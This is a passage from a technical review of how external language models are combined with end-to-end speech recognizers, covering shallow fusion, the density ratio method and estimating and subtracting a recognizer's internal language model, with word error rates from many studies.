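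*On Language Model Integration for RNN Transducer based Speech Recognition* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) offers an explanation for the missing words. At each step, a transducer either writes a token or outputs a blank and moves on through the audio. A language model lowers the score of every token but leaves the blank's score unchanged, so the transducer omits words. Subtracting the source model's log probability raises the score of every token. Google's tuned length settings fit this explanation. Shallow fusion did best with a reward of 0.6 per token, while the density ratio with equal weights did best with a penalty of 0.3.

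Zhou and colleagues then separated the two effects on difficult audiobook recordings. They subtracted a prior estimated from the recognizer, so their method is closely related to the density ratio but not identical to it. Shallow fusion had a word error rate of 5.1 percent. Adding a constant reward per token lowered it to 4.8 percent by cutting deletions from 0.9 to 0.5 percent. A modified subtraction, which changed the balance among words but left the blank unchanged, lowered the rate from 5.1 to 4.9 percent and reduced substitutions instead. The two together reached 4.6 percent, and ordinary subtraction reached 4.4 percent. Some of the improvement from subtraction therefore has little to do with the training domain, and a length reward can provide it too. This doesn't explain away Google's result, because McDermott and colleagues also gave shallow fusion a tuned length reward, but it matters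 for comparisons that omit the reward.

Subtraction also made the system easier to tune. With equal weights on the two language models and the length penalty at 0.3, the word error rates on the tuning queries were:

| Weight | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WER | 18.04 | 15.98 | 13.75 | 13.09 | 13.52 | 14.89 | 16.31 |

Any weight from 0.3 to 0.8 came within a point of the best result. For shallow fusion, with its length reward at 0.6, that range was only 0.2 to 0.4. The wider range may matter more than the last half point of accuracy to an engineer who can't tune the weight for every new kind of recording.

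When McDermott and colleagues let the two weights differ, word error rates were lowest when the target weight was about 0.1 higher than the source weight. Source and target weights of 0.3 and 0.4 gave 12.90 percent, 0.5 and 0.6 gave 12.66 percent, and 0.6 and 0.7 gave 12.83 percent. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5, with the same length setting, gave 13.48 percent, so the difference between the weights mattered much more than their level.

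### When there is some target audio

McDermott and colleagues also fine-tuned the recognizer on voice queries with audio, then applied both fusion methods again. The density ratio figures here use equal weights.

| Voice Search audio | Recognizer alone | Shallow fusion | Density ratio | Density ratio weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5 | 14.5 | 13.0 | 0.5 |
| 10 hours | 12.5 | 11.0 | 10.4 | 0.4 |
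| 100 hours | 10.6 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 hours | 9.5 | 8.8 | 8.5 | 0.3 |
| 21,000 hours | 7.8 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 0.1 |

Fine-tuning on ten hours of target audio lowered the recognizer's word error rate to 12.5 percent without any language model. This matches the best density ratio result without target audio, which required the text of 21 million queries. Some of the improvement from fine-tuning probably came from learning how voice queries sound, which text can't teach, but the recognizer also learned how people word them. Combining the two kinds of data worked better than using either alone. With ten hours of audio and separate weights for the two language models, the density ratio method reached 10.1 percent.

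The advantage over shallow fusion shrank from 1.5 points to 0.3 as the amount of fine-tuning audio increased, and the best weight fell from 0.5 to 0.1. Both changes are what we would expect from double counting, because fine-tuning replaces the recognizer's YouTube prior with a Voice Search prior and leaves less of the old one to remove. The subtracted model was still the YouTube one, so by the last row it represented a prior that the recognizer had mostly lost.

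All of these results come from one pair of domains at one company. The target text was also unusually good, since it was transcripts of real queries to the same service. McDermott and colleagues called for tests on other pairs of domains.

### Why the best weight is not 1

If Bayes' rule applied exactly, both weights would be 1. With those weights, the word error rate on the tuning queries was 16.31 percent, worse than the 14.83 percent for well-tuned shallow fusion. McDermott and colleagues call the need for weights a clear weakness of the method. They suggest that the prior inside the recognizer may be more limited than the language model they subtract.

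Suppose, for example, that the recognizer had absorbed only half of the 3-nat preference for "Karen". Subtracting all 3 nats would then remove 1.5 nats too many and tilt the result toward "Maren". A source weight of 0.5 would be about right.

There is good evidence that the recognizer's prior is weak. *Librispeech Transducer Model with Internal Language Model Prior Correction* (Zeyer, Merboldt and colleagues, 2021) estimated this prior by replacing the encoded audio with zeros or with its average, which gave perplexities of 47 and 31. A separate language model scored 15.4, though it had learned from different text. Zheng and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training the language model on the same transcripts as the recognizer. On audiobooks, perplexity was about 25 for this language model and about 50 for the recognizer's prior.

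Zheng and colleagues then tried subtracting a deliberately crude model, built from counts of only the 20,000 most frequent pairs of neighboring tokens in the transcripts. On one Chinese test, the character error rate, which counts wrong characters instead of wrong words, was 5.33 percent with the crude model and 5.65 percent with the full one. On four other tests, the two models' error rates differed by at most 0.2 points. The best weight for the crude model was still only 0.125 to 0.375, so using a weaker source model did not bring the weight close to 1.

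One check by Zheng and colleagues counts against the double counting explanation. When they trained the crude model on other text of the same size instead of the recognizer's transcripts, the result stayed at 5.33 percent on the Chinese test and went from 9.97 to 9.95 percent on an English one. They suggest that such a small model learns only basic statistics of the language, which are much the same across domains. If so, the subtraction mostly removed a general preference for common sequences, and little that was specific to the training domain.

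A weak prior in the recognizer also doesn't explain why the target weight, like the source weight, had to be lowered. In Google's sweep with the source weight at 0.5, raising the target weight from 0.6 to 0.75 increased the word error rate from 12.66 to 13.85 percent. The sweep kept the length setting fixed, so part of the increase may come from missing words that a larger length reward would have restored.

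Older recognizers had the opposite problem, because their acoustic models overcounted the evidence. In *Why has (reasonably accurate) Automatic Speech Recognition been so hard to achieve?*, Wegmann and Gillick (2010) routinely gave the language model a weight of 16. Their acoustic model treated each 10-millisecond frame as independent of its neighbors, so a long vowel counted as many separate pieces of evidence when it was closer to one. When they generated artificial speech from the acoustic model, which made the independence assumption true, a weight of 1 gave a word error rate of 0.2 percent and a weight of 16 gave 2.0 percent. *Calibration of Phone Likelihoods in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2016) also favors the false independence assumption as the explanation for the language model's high weight.

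Wegmann and Gillick relate the weight to how much one distrusts the acoustic model. By the same logic, a weight below 1 suggests distrust of the language models. The correction in the density ratio method is the difference between two estimates, each with errors that build up with every token. Shrinking the correction reduces the effect of those errors. This explanation is a guess, but overconfidence in the recognizer can't be the reason, because it would make the gaps between the recognizer's scores too large, which would call for weights above 1.

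### Smaller gains in later tests

Few later tests have matched Google's margin. The table shows error rates in percent for five adaptations to a new domain and one Hausa test. These are word error rates for English and Hausa, and character error rates for Chinese and Japanese. The two TED talk rows come from Zhou and colleagues (2021) and Zheng and colleagues (2022). Zheng and colleagues also ran the Chinese test, and Futami and Kawahara (2026) ran the Japanese and earnings call tests. The Hausa result comes from *Text-Only Domain Adaptation for Low-Resource Medical ASR* (Ankeli, Luqman and colleagues, 2026).

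| Test | Recognizer alone | Shallow fusion | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks to TED talks, 2021 | 20.3 | 16.4 | 15.0 |
| Audiobooks to TED talks, 2022 | 11.41 | 10.05 | 9.85 |
| Chinese, WenetSpeech to AISHELL-1 | 7.22 | 5.56 | 5.65 |
| Japanese, everyday to academic talks | 13.9 | 12.8 | 12.5 |
| Audiobooks to earnings calls | 11.2 | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| Hausa medical sentences | 29.56 | 23.55 | 23.33 |

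The two TED talk rows use the same pair of domains, but subtraction gained 1.4 points for Zhou and colleagues and 0.2 for Zheng and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to their better recognizer. Another likely cause is the length reward. Zheng and colleagues tuned one for every method, while Zhou and colleagues deliberately left it out, so subtraction also had to correct the deletions that shallow fusion caused. In Zheng and colleagues' tuning, the full source model got a weight of 0.125 in four of five tasks and zero in the fifth, where nothing was subtracted.

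The newest result, from November 2026, is for Hausa, and it shows no clear benefit from subtraction. The difference between shallow fusion and the density ratio was not statistically significant (p = 0.423), and the tuned source weight was 0.1, the lowest value that Ankeli and colleagues allowed. But the test conditions made it hard for subtraction to help. Their recognizer was a CTC model, which learns little about which words follow which, so it should have had little prior to remove. They had to train the source model on stand-in text, including tweets and image descriptions. Subtraction was used only to re-rank 50 candidates from shallow fusion, and it changed 28 of 250 transcripts. The choice of target text also made little difference, with a general Hausa language model giving 23.96 percent and one trained on health news giving 23.55 percent.

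Futami and Kawahara's results are harder to attribute to the set-up, because they used speech LLMs, had the real training transcripts, and subtracted the source model throughout the search. Subtraction lowered the character error rate from 12.8 to 12.5 percent for the Japanese talks and the word error rate from 9.1 to 9.0 percent for the earnings calls. It required a third model of about a billion parameters, which raised computing time by 10 percent or more over shallow fusion. Many engineers would not add that much computation for gains this small. Schmitt and colleagues also use a CTC recognizer in their shallow fusion system from March 2026, but they subtract nothing.

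### Subtracting inside the model's weights

Futami and Kawahara's main proposal avoids the cost of extra models by moving the arithmetic from the scores to the weights. It relies on LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that leaves a pretrained model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of additions to them, called an adapter. Starting from the same pretrained language model, they train one adapter for speech recognition in the source domain, one for target-domain text, and one for source-domain text. Then they combine them:

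merged weights = pretrained weights + recognition adapter + a × target text adapter − b × source text adapter

This is the counterpart of shallow fusion when b is zero, and of the density ratio when both terms are used. The idea is that the step from source text to target text should also turn a source-domain recognizer into a target-domain one.

On the Japanese academic talks, adding the target adapter lowered the character error rate from 13.9 to 13.6 percent, and also subtracting the source adapter lowered it to 13.3 percent. A refinement called TIES-merging discards the smaller half of the changes in each adapter, along with changes that pull a weight in conflicting directions. It lowered the error rate without subtraction to 13.4 percent, but the rate with subtraction stayed at 13.3 percent. On the earnings calls, TIES-merging reached 10.6 percent with or without subtraction. These results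 all fall well short of shallow fusion, but the methods can be combined. Merging plus the density ratio gave the best result on both datasets, 12.4 percent on the academic talks and 8.8 percent on the earnings calls. Merging also works when the recognizer keeps only one candidate, and in that setting it beat the density ratio on the Japanese talks.

Futami and Kawahara describe the collapse of recognition at high values of a as a problem of aligning speech and text. The text adapter was trained without audio, but it changes the same attention layers that the model uses to take in the audio, so too much of it probably damages the model's ability to use the recording at all. Shallow fusion, unlike merging, keeps the recognizer's own score for each transcript separate. If λ is too large, the wrong transcript may win, but the recognizer's scores are unchanged and lowering λ restores their influence.

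### Keeping the old prior on purpose

Subtraction raises the error rate in the source domain. When Futami and Kawahara subtracted the source adapter, the character error rate on everyday talks rose from 4.8 to 5.1 percent, or to 4.9 percent with TIES-merging. Adding only the target adapter left it at 4.8 percent. The increase doesn't matter if the recognizer has moved permanently to a new domain, but a voice assistant has to handle new requests without getting worse at the old ones.

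Choudhury, Gandhe and colleagues, in *A Likelihood Ratio Based Domain Adaptation Method for E2E Models*, designed a method for Amazon's Alexa with this in mind. They compute the same ratio, the log probability of a word under a target-domain model minus its log probability under a model of general requests, but use it as a bonus only when it exceeds a threshold. In "tune into the freiburg game", the target model scores "freiburg" at −6.87 and the general model scores it at −15.64. The difference of 8.77 is above the threshold of 3, so "freiburg" gets a bonus. "Game" has a difference of 2.45 and gets no bonus. In "play some music", every difference is negative, so a full subtraction would penalize the phrase, but this method leaves its score unchanged.

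Choudhury and colleagues tested this on 144 new domains, with the bonus multiplied by 0.25. The word error rate fell by a relative 2.6 percent overall, and by more than 10 percent in 56 of the domains. On general requests it rose by 0.3 percent. Lower thresholds gave bonuses to more phrases and caused more errors on general requests. Some of the largest gains came in domains without rare words, such as paying for gas, where people phrase their requests differently from the music and smart-home commands that dominate Alexa's traffic. The researchers didn't compare their method with the density ratio because they didn't want to remove the recognizer's prior completely.

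## Can a recognizer's built-in language model be estimated and removed?

The density ratio method approximates the recognizer's prior with a separately trained language model and subtracts it. Several groups have instead tried to estimate the prior from the recognizer itself.

### Averaging over all recordings

The internal language model is the distribution over word sequences that results from averaging a recognizer's output over every possible recording, with each recording weighted by its probability:

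P_internal(words) = sum over all audio of P(audio) × P(words | audio)

Suppose a domain contained only three equally probable recordings. Two are of "call Karen", and for each the recognizer gives "Karen" a probability of 0.98 and "Maren" 0.02. The third is of "call Maren", and the recognizer gives "Maren" 0.90 and "Karen" 0.10. The internal language model is the average of these probabilities over the three recordings, which is 0.69 for "Karen" and 0.31 for "Maren".

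A perfect recognizer would average 2/3 and 1/3, the true frequencies in the domain, and the density ratio method would then estimate the same quantity from the transcripts. Real recognizers are imperfect, and the subtraction has to remove their actual preferences, including the mistaken parts.

With real speech, nobody can compute the sum, because it runs over every possible sound wave. Averaging over a sample of recordings helps little with whole sentences, because the recognizer gives any particular sentence a probability near zero for almost every recording. The beam search also needs the sum for every candidate token at every step.

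### Replacing the audio with zeros

The usual shortcut for estimating the built-in language model is to run the recognizer with its audio input blanked out and use its predictions from the text alone. *Hybrid Autoregressive Transducer (HAT)* (Variani, Rybach and colleagues, 2020) worked out when this is justified.

In a transducer, an encoder turns the audio into one vector per frame, f, and a prediction network turns the text so far into another vector, g. A joint network, J, takes their sum and gives every token a score:

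scores = J(f + g)

Exponentiating the scores and dividing by their total turns them into probabilities. The shortcut sets f to zero and uses J(g) instead.

The estimate works if the joint network is roughly additive, meaning J(f + g) ≈ J(f) + J(g). A token's probability is then proportional to exp(J(f)) × exp(J(g)). Averaging over recordings affects only the first factor, so the second factor contains everything the recognizer has learned about which token follows which text.

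The joint network usually contains a tanh function, which is nearly a straight line close to zero and flattens out further away. This makes tanh nearly additive for small inputs, where tanh(0.2) + tanh(0.3) is 0.49 and tanh(0.5) is 0.46. It is far from additive for large inputs, where tanh(2) + tanh(2) is 1.93 and tanh(4) is 1.00. Variani and colleagues checked the 768 components of f + g on their test recordings and found that the averages, and most of the range within one standard deviation of them, fell in the nearly straight part.

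The proof also treats the averaged audio factor as the same for every token. That doesn't follow from additivity, because J(f) contains a separate score for each token. If the encoder tends to give common tokens higher scores regardless of the recording, this preference is part of the internal language model, but setting f to zero leaves it out of the estimate.

### A transducer with a separable prior

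Variani and colleagues designed the hybrid autoregressive transducer (HAT) to make this estimate easy. An ordinary transducer uses a single distribution over the blank and the tokens. HAT computes the probability of a blank and, separately, a distribution over the tokens for the case where there is no blank. With the audio set to zero, this token distribution is the estimated internal language model.

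*On Minimum Word Error Rate Training of the Hybrid Autoregressive Transducer* (2020) attributes its more accurate estimate of the built-in language model to modeling the blank separately from the other labels. Zhou and colleagues argue that this separation is unnecessary, showing that deleting the blank's score in an ordinary transducer and rescaling the rest is equivalent. They recommend keeping the single distribution because it helps prevent the blank from becoming so dominant that the recognizer omits words.

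Google trained HAT on 40 million voice queries and tested it on 25 hours of voice queries. With an external language model, HAT had a word error rate of 6.6 percent, compared with 8.0 percent for an ordinary transducer of the same size that also used one. Only HAT had its internal language model subtracted, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of HAT's design from that of the subtraction.

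The best weights were 2.5 for the recognizer, 1 for the external language model and 0.95 for the internal one. Relative to the recognizer, the two language models had weights of 0.40 and 0.38, so even with the prior estimated from the recognizer itself, the weights were below the 1 that Bayes' rule prescribes.

Variani and colleagues also found that the internal language model got better at predicting text for the first few passes through the training data, then got steadily worse, on both training and test text. HAT, which predicted phonemes (speech sounds), was as accurate when given only the last two phonemes as when given the whole history. They concluded that the part of the network that processes text doesn't behave like a language model.

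### Estimating the prior of an existing recognizer

HAT has to be trained from the start. *Internal Language Model Estimation for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition*, from a team at Microsoft, applied the zeroing step to existing recognizers without further training. For a transducer, it set the encoder's contribution to zero, removed the blank, and rescaled the remaining probabilities. For an encoder-decoder, it zeroed the attention vector, which summarizes the relevant part of the recording at each step. The paper's decoder adds this vector to the vector for the previous token, so zeroing it leaves only information from the text.

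The additivity condition looks much less likely to hold for the encoder-decoder than for the transducer, because J in the encoder-decoder includes a two-layer recurrent network, while the transducer has only a small joint network.

Both recognizers had learned from 30,000 hours of speech from Microsoft services, including voice search, dictation, commands and conversations. The out-of-domain test was LibriSpeech, a public collection of read audiobooks, which has an easier test set ("clean") and a harder one ("other"). The external language model for it learned from more than 800 million words of book text. For in-domain dictation and meetings, the team used a language model trained on two billion words of mostly conversational text. These are the word error rates in percent:

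| Recognizer and test | Alone | Shallow fusion | Density ratio | Internal estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transducer, LibriSpeech clean | 8.97 | 7.53 | 6.74 | 6.36 |
| Transducer, LibriSpeech other | 20.23 | 18.88 | 18.07 | 17.01 |
| Transducer, dictation | 16.16 | 15.77 | 15.64 | 14.70 |
| Transducer, meetings | 20.64 | 20.47 | 20.60 | 19.97 |
| Encoder-decoder, LibriSpeech clean | 8.61 | 5.33 | 5.09 | 4.87 |
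| Encoder-decoder, LibriSpeech other | 22.04 | 13.39 | 12.86 | 12.31 |
| Encoder-decoder, dictation | 14.08 | 12.96 | 12.89 | 12.36 |
| Encoder-decoder, meetings | 19.46 | 18.87 | 18.85 | 18.25 |

The internal estimate performed best in every row. On the clean audiobooks, the tuned weight of the transducer's external language model rose from 0.12 under shallow fusion to 0.17 with the density ratio and 0.30 with the internal estimate. Removing more of the built-in language model's influence allowed a larger weight on the external one.

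The relative gains over shallow fusion were smaller in-domain, at 2.4 to 6.8 percent, than on audiobooks, at 8.1 to 15.5 percent. The in-domain tests had no foreign domain to remove, and the team attributes the gains to replacing a weak internal language model with one trained on far more text. The meetings test contained only about 5,000 words, so the transducer's half-point gain there amounts to about 25 words.

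The scoring formula also included no length reward. Zhou and colleagues showed that subtracting a language model's score raises every token's score relative to the blank, so some of the transducer's gain probably came from restoring missing words. But the density ratio has the same effect, so this alone doesn't explain why the internal estimate did better.

### Why subtract such a poor language model?

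Subtracting the estimated internal language models gave better transcripts than subtracting the separate language model used for the density ratio, even though the estimates were worse language models. On text like the recognizers' own training transcripts, the transducer's internal language model had a perplexity of 99.4 and the encoder-decoder's had 796.7, compared with 30.1 for the separate model. Random guessing would give a perplexity of about 4,000.

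One answer is that perplexity measures how well a model predicts what people say, whereas the subtraction should match the recognizer's own prior, which may be crude. This fits the results in HAT, where the internal language model's predictions got better and then worse during training. The Microsoft team found the same pattern in both of its recognizers. A recognizer is trained to get transcripts right given the audio, which doesn't require its text component to predict well on its own.

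But part of the poor perplexity comes from the zeros. A decoder never receives an all-zero summary of the recording during training, so its response to one may be a poor guide to its usual preferences. Zeineldeen, Glushko and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University tried other replacements in *Investigating Methods to Improve Language Model Integration for Attention-based Encoder-Decoder ASR Models* (2021). One was the encoder's average output over the training data, which retains any preference present in the encoder's output for every recording. Another was the Mini-LSTM, a small network that produces a replacement for the attention vector from the text so far. They trained it to make the internal language model's perplexity as low as possible while leaving the recognizer unchanged.

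They tested one recognizer on telephone calls and another, trained on audiobooks, on audiobooks and TED talks. The error rates are for the RT03 telephone set, the harder LibriSpeech set and the TED talk test set.

| Method | Perplexity, telephone | WER, telephone | Perplexity, audiobooks | WER, audiobooks | WER, TED talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow fusion | – | 15.7 | – | 7.59 | 19.3 |
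| Density ratio | – | 15.3 | – | 7.22 | 17.8 |
| Zeros | 114.2 | 15.6 | 741 | 6.96 | 18.3 |
| Average encoder output | 65.1 | 15.0 | 543 | 6.76 | 17.5 |
| Mini-LSTM | 25.6 | 14.8 | 311 | 6.53 | 16.9 |

In this table, internal estimates with lower perplexity gave lower error rates. So the decoder had learned a better prior than zeroing captured, and removing more of it helped. The density ratio also beat zeroing on telephone calls and TED talks, so Microsoft's ranking of the two methods doesn't always hold. On telephone calls, the tuned weight for the zeroed estimate was only 0.02, so the system subtracted almost nothing.

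Zeroing works better for transducers. Zhou and colleagues tested a transducer trained on audiobooks on TED talks and got word error rates of 15.0 percent with the density ratio, 14.6 with the average encoder output, and 14.4 with either zeros or the Mini-LSTM. They then trained the Mini-LSTM with a second goal, that the joint network should split into a text part and an audio part as the proof requires. This lowered the rate to 14.0 percent. Zeros may do less harm in a transducer because its joint network is much simpler than a full decoder.

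When Zeyer and colleagues estimated their transducer's internal language model by replacing the encoder output with zeros, its perplexity fell from 82.8 after 8 training passes to 45.1 after 32, then rose slightly to 47.1 after 133. When they used the average encoder output instead, perplexity kept falling, from 67.5 to 32.9 and then 31.4. The zeros may therefore partly explain why other groups saw the internal language model get worse during training. However, Zeyer and colleagues averaged over each recording separately, and such an average still carries some information about the words, so the comparison is not clean. The lower perplexity also didn't reliably lead to better transcripts. With their strongest external language model, the word error rate on the harder test set was 5.74 percent with the average and 5.60 percent with zeros.

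### The encoder's share of the prior

Zeroing may also work because the estimate shares the recognizer's weights and therefore its quirks. A separately trained language model has different quirks, so subtracting it adds those to the total instead of canceling the recognizer's.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relation between Internal Language Model and Sequence Discriminative Training*, found some support for this through a different kind of training. They trained a finished transducer further, combining its score with an external language model's so that the correct transcript would score higher than its competitors. In theory, the ideal result is a recognizer with the external model's prior already divided out.

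On the harder LibriSpeech test set, the original transducer had a word error rate of 4.9 percent with shallow fusion and 4.3 percent with the zeroed estimate subtracted. After the extra training, shallow fusion alone reached 4.3 percent, and subtraction no longer lowered it, apparently because the training had already removed what subtraction would have removed.

Retraining barely changed the zeroed estimate. Its perplexity was 23 both before and after, and subtracting the new estimate from the old recognizer gave the same error rates as subtracting the old estimate. With shallow fusion, the error rate was 4.4 percent when only the encoder came from the retrained recognizer, and 4.6 percent when only the prediction and joint networks did. Much of the recognizer's effective prior therefore appears to be in the encoder, which zeroing removes from the calculation.

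They infer that the text-only estimate works because it correlates strongly with the encoder's share, and that this may be why it beats the density ratio. The inference is reasonable but indirect, since nobody can compute the true internal language model to check the estimate against it. The result also limits the estimate's use, because a recognizer's effective prior can change a great deal while the estimate stays the same. The estimate is still useful as a correction, but it measures the prior poorly.

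The same experiments test whether zeroing helps only by restoring missing words. Lowering the blank's probability, without any subtraction, cut the original transducer's error rate from 4.9 to 4.7 percent. The density ratio also reached 4.7 percent. The zeroed estimate reached 4.3 percent, so some of its improvement must come from rebalancing among words.

### Training the recognizer to match the estimate

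If the estimate is inaccurate because the recognizer wasn't built for it, one remedy is to change the recognizer. Meng, Kanda and colleagues (2021), in *Internal Language Model Training for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition*, from the same Microsoft group, added a second goal to training:

total loss = recognition loss + α × internal language model loss

The second term is low when the recognizer, with its audio set to zero, predicts the training transcripts well. It updates only the parts that process text. With α at 0.4 for the transducer and 1.0 for the encoder-decoder, the perplexities fell from 99.4 to 52.0 and from 796.7 to 46.1. These are the word error rates on the clean LibriSpeech set:

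| Method | Transducer, before | Transducer, after | Encoder-decoder, before | Encoder-decoder, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8.97 | 8.37 | 8.61 | 7.47 |
| Shallow fusion | 7.53 | 6.47 | 5.33 | 6.61 |
| Density ratio | 6.74 | 5.61 | 5.09 | 4.85 |
| Internal estimate | 6.36 | 5.30 | 4.87 | 3.65 |

The encoder-decoder's results with shallow fusion got worse. The recognizer now had a stronger prior from Microsoft's services, and shallow fusion added a prior from books without removing the old one. On dictation and conversations, where the old prior suited the speech, results with shallow fusion improved. This is some of the most direct evidence for double counting, though the transducer shows no such loss.

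The transducer's gains are harder to interpret. Meng and colleagues started from the fully trained recognizer and trained it further, so some of the improvement may come from longer training. Zhou and colleagues limited the extra training and froze the encoder to guard against this. In their TED talk test, the added loss lowered the word error rate with zeros by only 0.2 points, from 14.4 to 14.2 percent, and it didn't help on audiobooks. Variani and colleagues had tried a similar loss on HAT, and the internal language model improved but the word error rate stayed the same.

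Another remedy is to keep the recognizer from forming a strong prior, instead of subtracting the prior later. Zeineldeen and colleagues trained an encoder-decoder together with an external language model, so that the recognizer could rely on it for word order. On the harder audiobook set, this gave an error rate of 6.81 percent without subtraction, compared with 7.59 percent for ordinary shallow fusion and 6.53 percent for the Mini-LSTM. Shrinking the decoder from 1,000 units to between 100 and 500 also made the external language model more useful, but the final error rates were higher than with the full decoder.

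A third option is to train the internal language model on new text to replace what it had learned. In *Modular Hybrid Autoregressive Transducer*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed HAT's structure for this purpose, so that the encoder produces acoustic scores and the label decoder produces separate internal language model scores.

### Learning the difference between two language models

Subtracting the internal estimate during the search is slow, because the decoder has to run twice at every step, once with the audio and once without. *Residual Language Model for End-to-end Speech Recognition* measured decoding with the internal estimate at 0.58 times the speed of shallow fusion. The density ratio method ran at 0.92 times the speed of shallow fusion, even though it uses an extra model.

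The residual language model replaces the two language model terms with one. Its training target is the difference between them, computed on text from the target domain:

residual(words) ≈ log P_target(words) − γ × log P_internal(words)

At run time, the system adds this single score to the recognizer's, as in shallow fusion. The score doesn't have to be a probability, so the model can skip normalizing its outputs to sum to 1. Decoding ran slightly faster than with shallow fusion.

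An inaccurate internal estimate is a problem here too, because if it gives an ordinary token a probability near zero, the target grows toward infinity. The researchers, at Sony and Carnegie Mellon University, therefore flattened the estimate before subtracting it. Without the flattening, the error rate in a Japanese test rose from 22.7 to 24.1 percent.

The table gives word error rates for English and character error rates for Japanese and Chinese. The first two rows show cross-domain results, and the other three show results within a single domain.

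| Test | Shallow fusion | Density ratio | Internal estimate | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks to TED talks | 12.6 | 12.7 | 12.2 | 12.1 |
| Japanese lectures to television | 24.6 | 21.9 | 23.7 | 22.7 |
| Chinese read speech | 6.3 | – | 6.4 | 6.1 |
| Japanese lectures, first test set | 6.0 | – | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| LibriSpeech other | 5.2 | – | 5.2 | 5.3 |

The residual model barely improves on the internal estimate on TED talks, so its main advantage there is speed. The density ratio performed clearly better than the other methods in the Japanese cross-domain test. Within a domain, subtracting the internal estimate was no better than shallow fusion on LibriSpeech and slightly worse on the other two sets, which contradicts the steady in-domain gains found at Microsoft.

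### Protecting speech from other domains

All of these tests assume that the engineer knows which domain the speech comes from. A deployed recognizer often has no such information, and a prior tuned for one subject can do serious damage to another. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Internal Language Model Estimation Based Adaptive Language Model Fusion for Domain Adaptation*, at ByteDance, measured the damage in Mandarin and proposed a way to limit it. At each step, their method subtracts the internal score and then adds back whichever weighted score is higher, the internal or the external:

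score = recognizer − λ_I × internal + max(λ_I × internal, λ × external)

If the external score is higher than the internal score, the candidate gets a bonus equal to the difference. Otherwise the internal score cancels out, leaving only the recognizer's score. The language models can therefore raise a candidate's score but never lower it, much as in the bonus method for Alexa.

In the "call Maren" example, suppose the internal language model gives the names the same scores as the source model did, −11 for "Maren" and −8 for "Karen". With both weights at 0.5 and the phrase treated as one step, the weighted scores for "Maren" are −5.5 from the internal model and −6 from the external one. The external score is lower, so "Maren" gets no bonus and stays at −1. The weighted scores for "Karen" are −4 and −3.5, so it gains 0.5 and reaches −2.5. The correct name wins by 1.5 nats, slightly more than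 with the density ratio.

Ma and colleagues tuned the weights only for the target domain, then tested the same settings on general speech. The table shows character error rates in percent for two of their set-ups. The book search columns are for a transducer with a neural language model, and the medical columns are for an encoder-decoder with a language model based on counts of short word sequences.

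| Method | Book search | General speech | Medical | General speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizer alone | 21.88 | 13.89 | 4.70 | 8.99 |
| Shallow fusion | 14.89 | 28.55 | 3.61 | 32.79 |
| Internal estimate subtracted | 10.47 | 20.36 | 3.30 | 20.80 |
| Adaptive | 13.35 | 14.81 | 2.94 | 9.18 |

Shallow fusion with a medical language model improved results on medical speech by about one point but more than tripled the errors on everything else. Subtraction alone removed some of these added errors but left most of them. The adaptive method removed nearly all of them and also gave the best result on medical speech. On book search, however, it did almost 3 points worse than plain subtraction.

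The method depends on the quality of the internal estimate, which determines when the external language model influences the output. When Ma and colleagues allowed recognition of general speech to worsen by at most 3 percent relative, adaptive fusion reached 2.95 percent on medical speech using the average encoder output and 4.18 percent using zeros. Plain subtraction with zeros exceeded the limit at every setting they tried.

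### Recognizers with no decoder to run

Encoder-decoders and speech LLMs each have a component that can run without audio, but a CTC recognizer has only an encoder. Its output layer labels each frame without access to earlier labels, so in theory it has no internal language model beyond a preference for common tokens. But its encoder processes the whole recording, and a powerful encoder can learn which sounds, and so which words, tend to go together.

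Yang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Label-Context-Dependent Internal Language Model Estimation for CTC*, estimated a recognizer's built-in language model by training a small language model to imitate the recognizer's next-token predictions. The obvious version failed because the recognizer, given a transcript and the matching recording, put almost all the probability on the correct token. The small model therefore became an ordinary language model of the transcripts.

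The solution uses the earlier definition of the internal language model as an average over audio. The researchers also paired each transcript with other recordings from the same training batch and trained the small model to imitate the recognizer's predictions for those mismatched pairs. The wrong audio doesn't support the transcript, so the recognizer's predictions depend more on its internal language model. A second version hid the sound of each token with 40 percent probability.

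They trained the recognizer on LibriSpeech and tested it on TED talks. In percent, the word error rates were:

| What was subtracted | Perplexity on TED talks | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (shallow fusion) | – | 15.9 |
| Frequencies of single tokens | 1307 | 14.9 |
| Language model of the transcripts | 278 | 14.5 |
| Imitation, own recordings only | 255 | 14.4 |
| Imitation, some sounds hidden | 286 | 14.0 |
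| Imitation, other recordings mixed in | 297 | 13.8 |

Every estimate that used earlier tokens did better than the token frequencies, good evidence that the CTC recognizer had learned something about word order. The token frequencies still account for almost half of the improvement over shallow fusion. They may have helped mainly by raising tokens relative to the blank, since a much cruder correction worked nearly as well on familiar speech. On the harder LibriSpeech test set, shallow fusion had a word error rate of 5.3 percent, and all the methods in the table lowered it to 4.8 or 4.9 percent.

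The perplexity results contradict the earlier encoder-decoder results. Among the four estimates that used earlier tokens, the one with the highest perplexity gave the fewest errors. Yang and colleagues found no correlation between perplexity and word error rate, and chose among versions of the small model by running the whole recognizer on held-out speech.

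## What changes when the recognizer is itself built on a large language model?

The recognizers in the last section learned their built-in prior from speech transcripts, but a speech LLM gets a much stronger one from its pretrained language model.

### The parts of a speech LLM

An audio encoder turns the recording into a sequence of vectors. An adapter shortens that sequence and converts it into the kind of vectors the language model uses for text. The language model takes these vectors and an instruction to transcribe, and writes the transcript token by token. Saon, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Speculative Decoding for LLM-based ASR with CTC Encoder Drafts*, describe a recognizer of this kind from IBM, with a 440-million-parameter encoder, a 37-million-parameter adapter and a language model of about a billion parameters. Its language model receives ten vectors for each second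 of speech.

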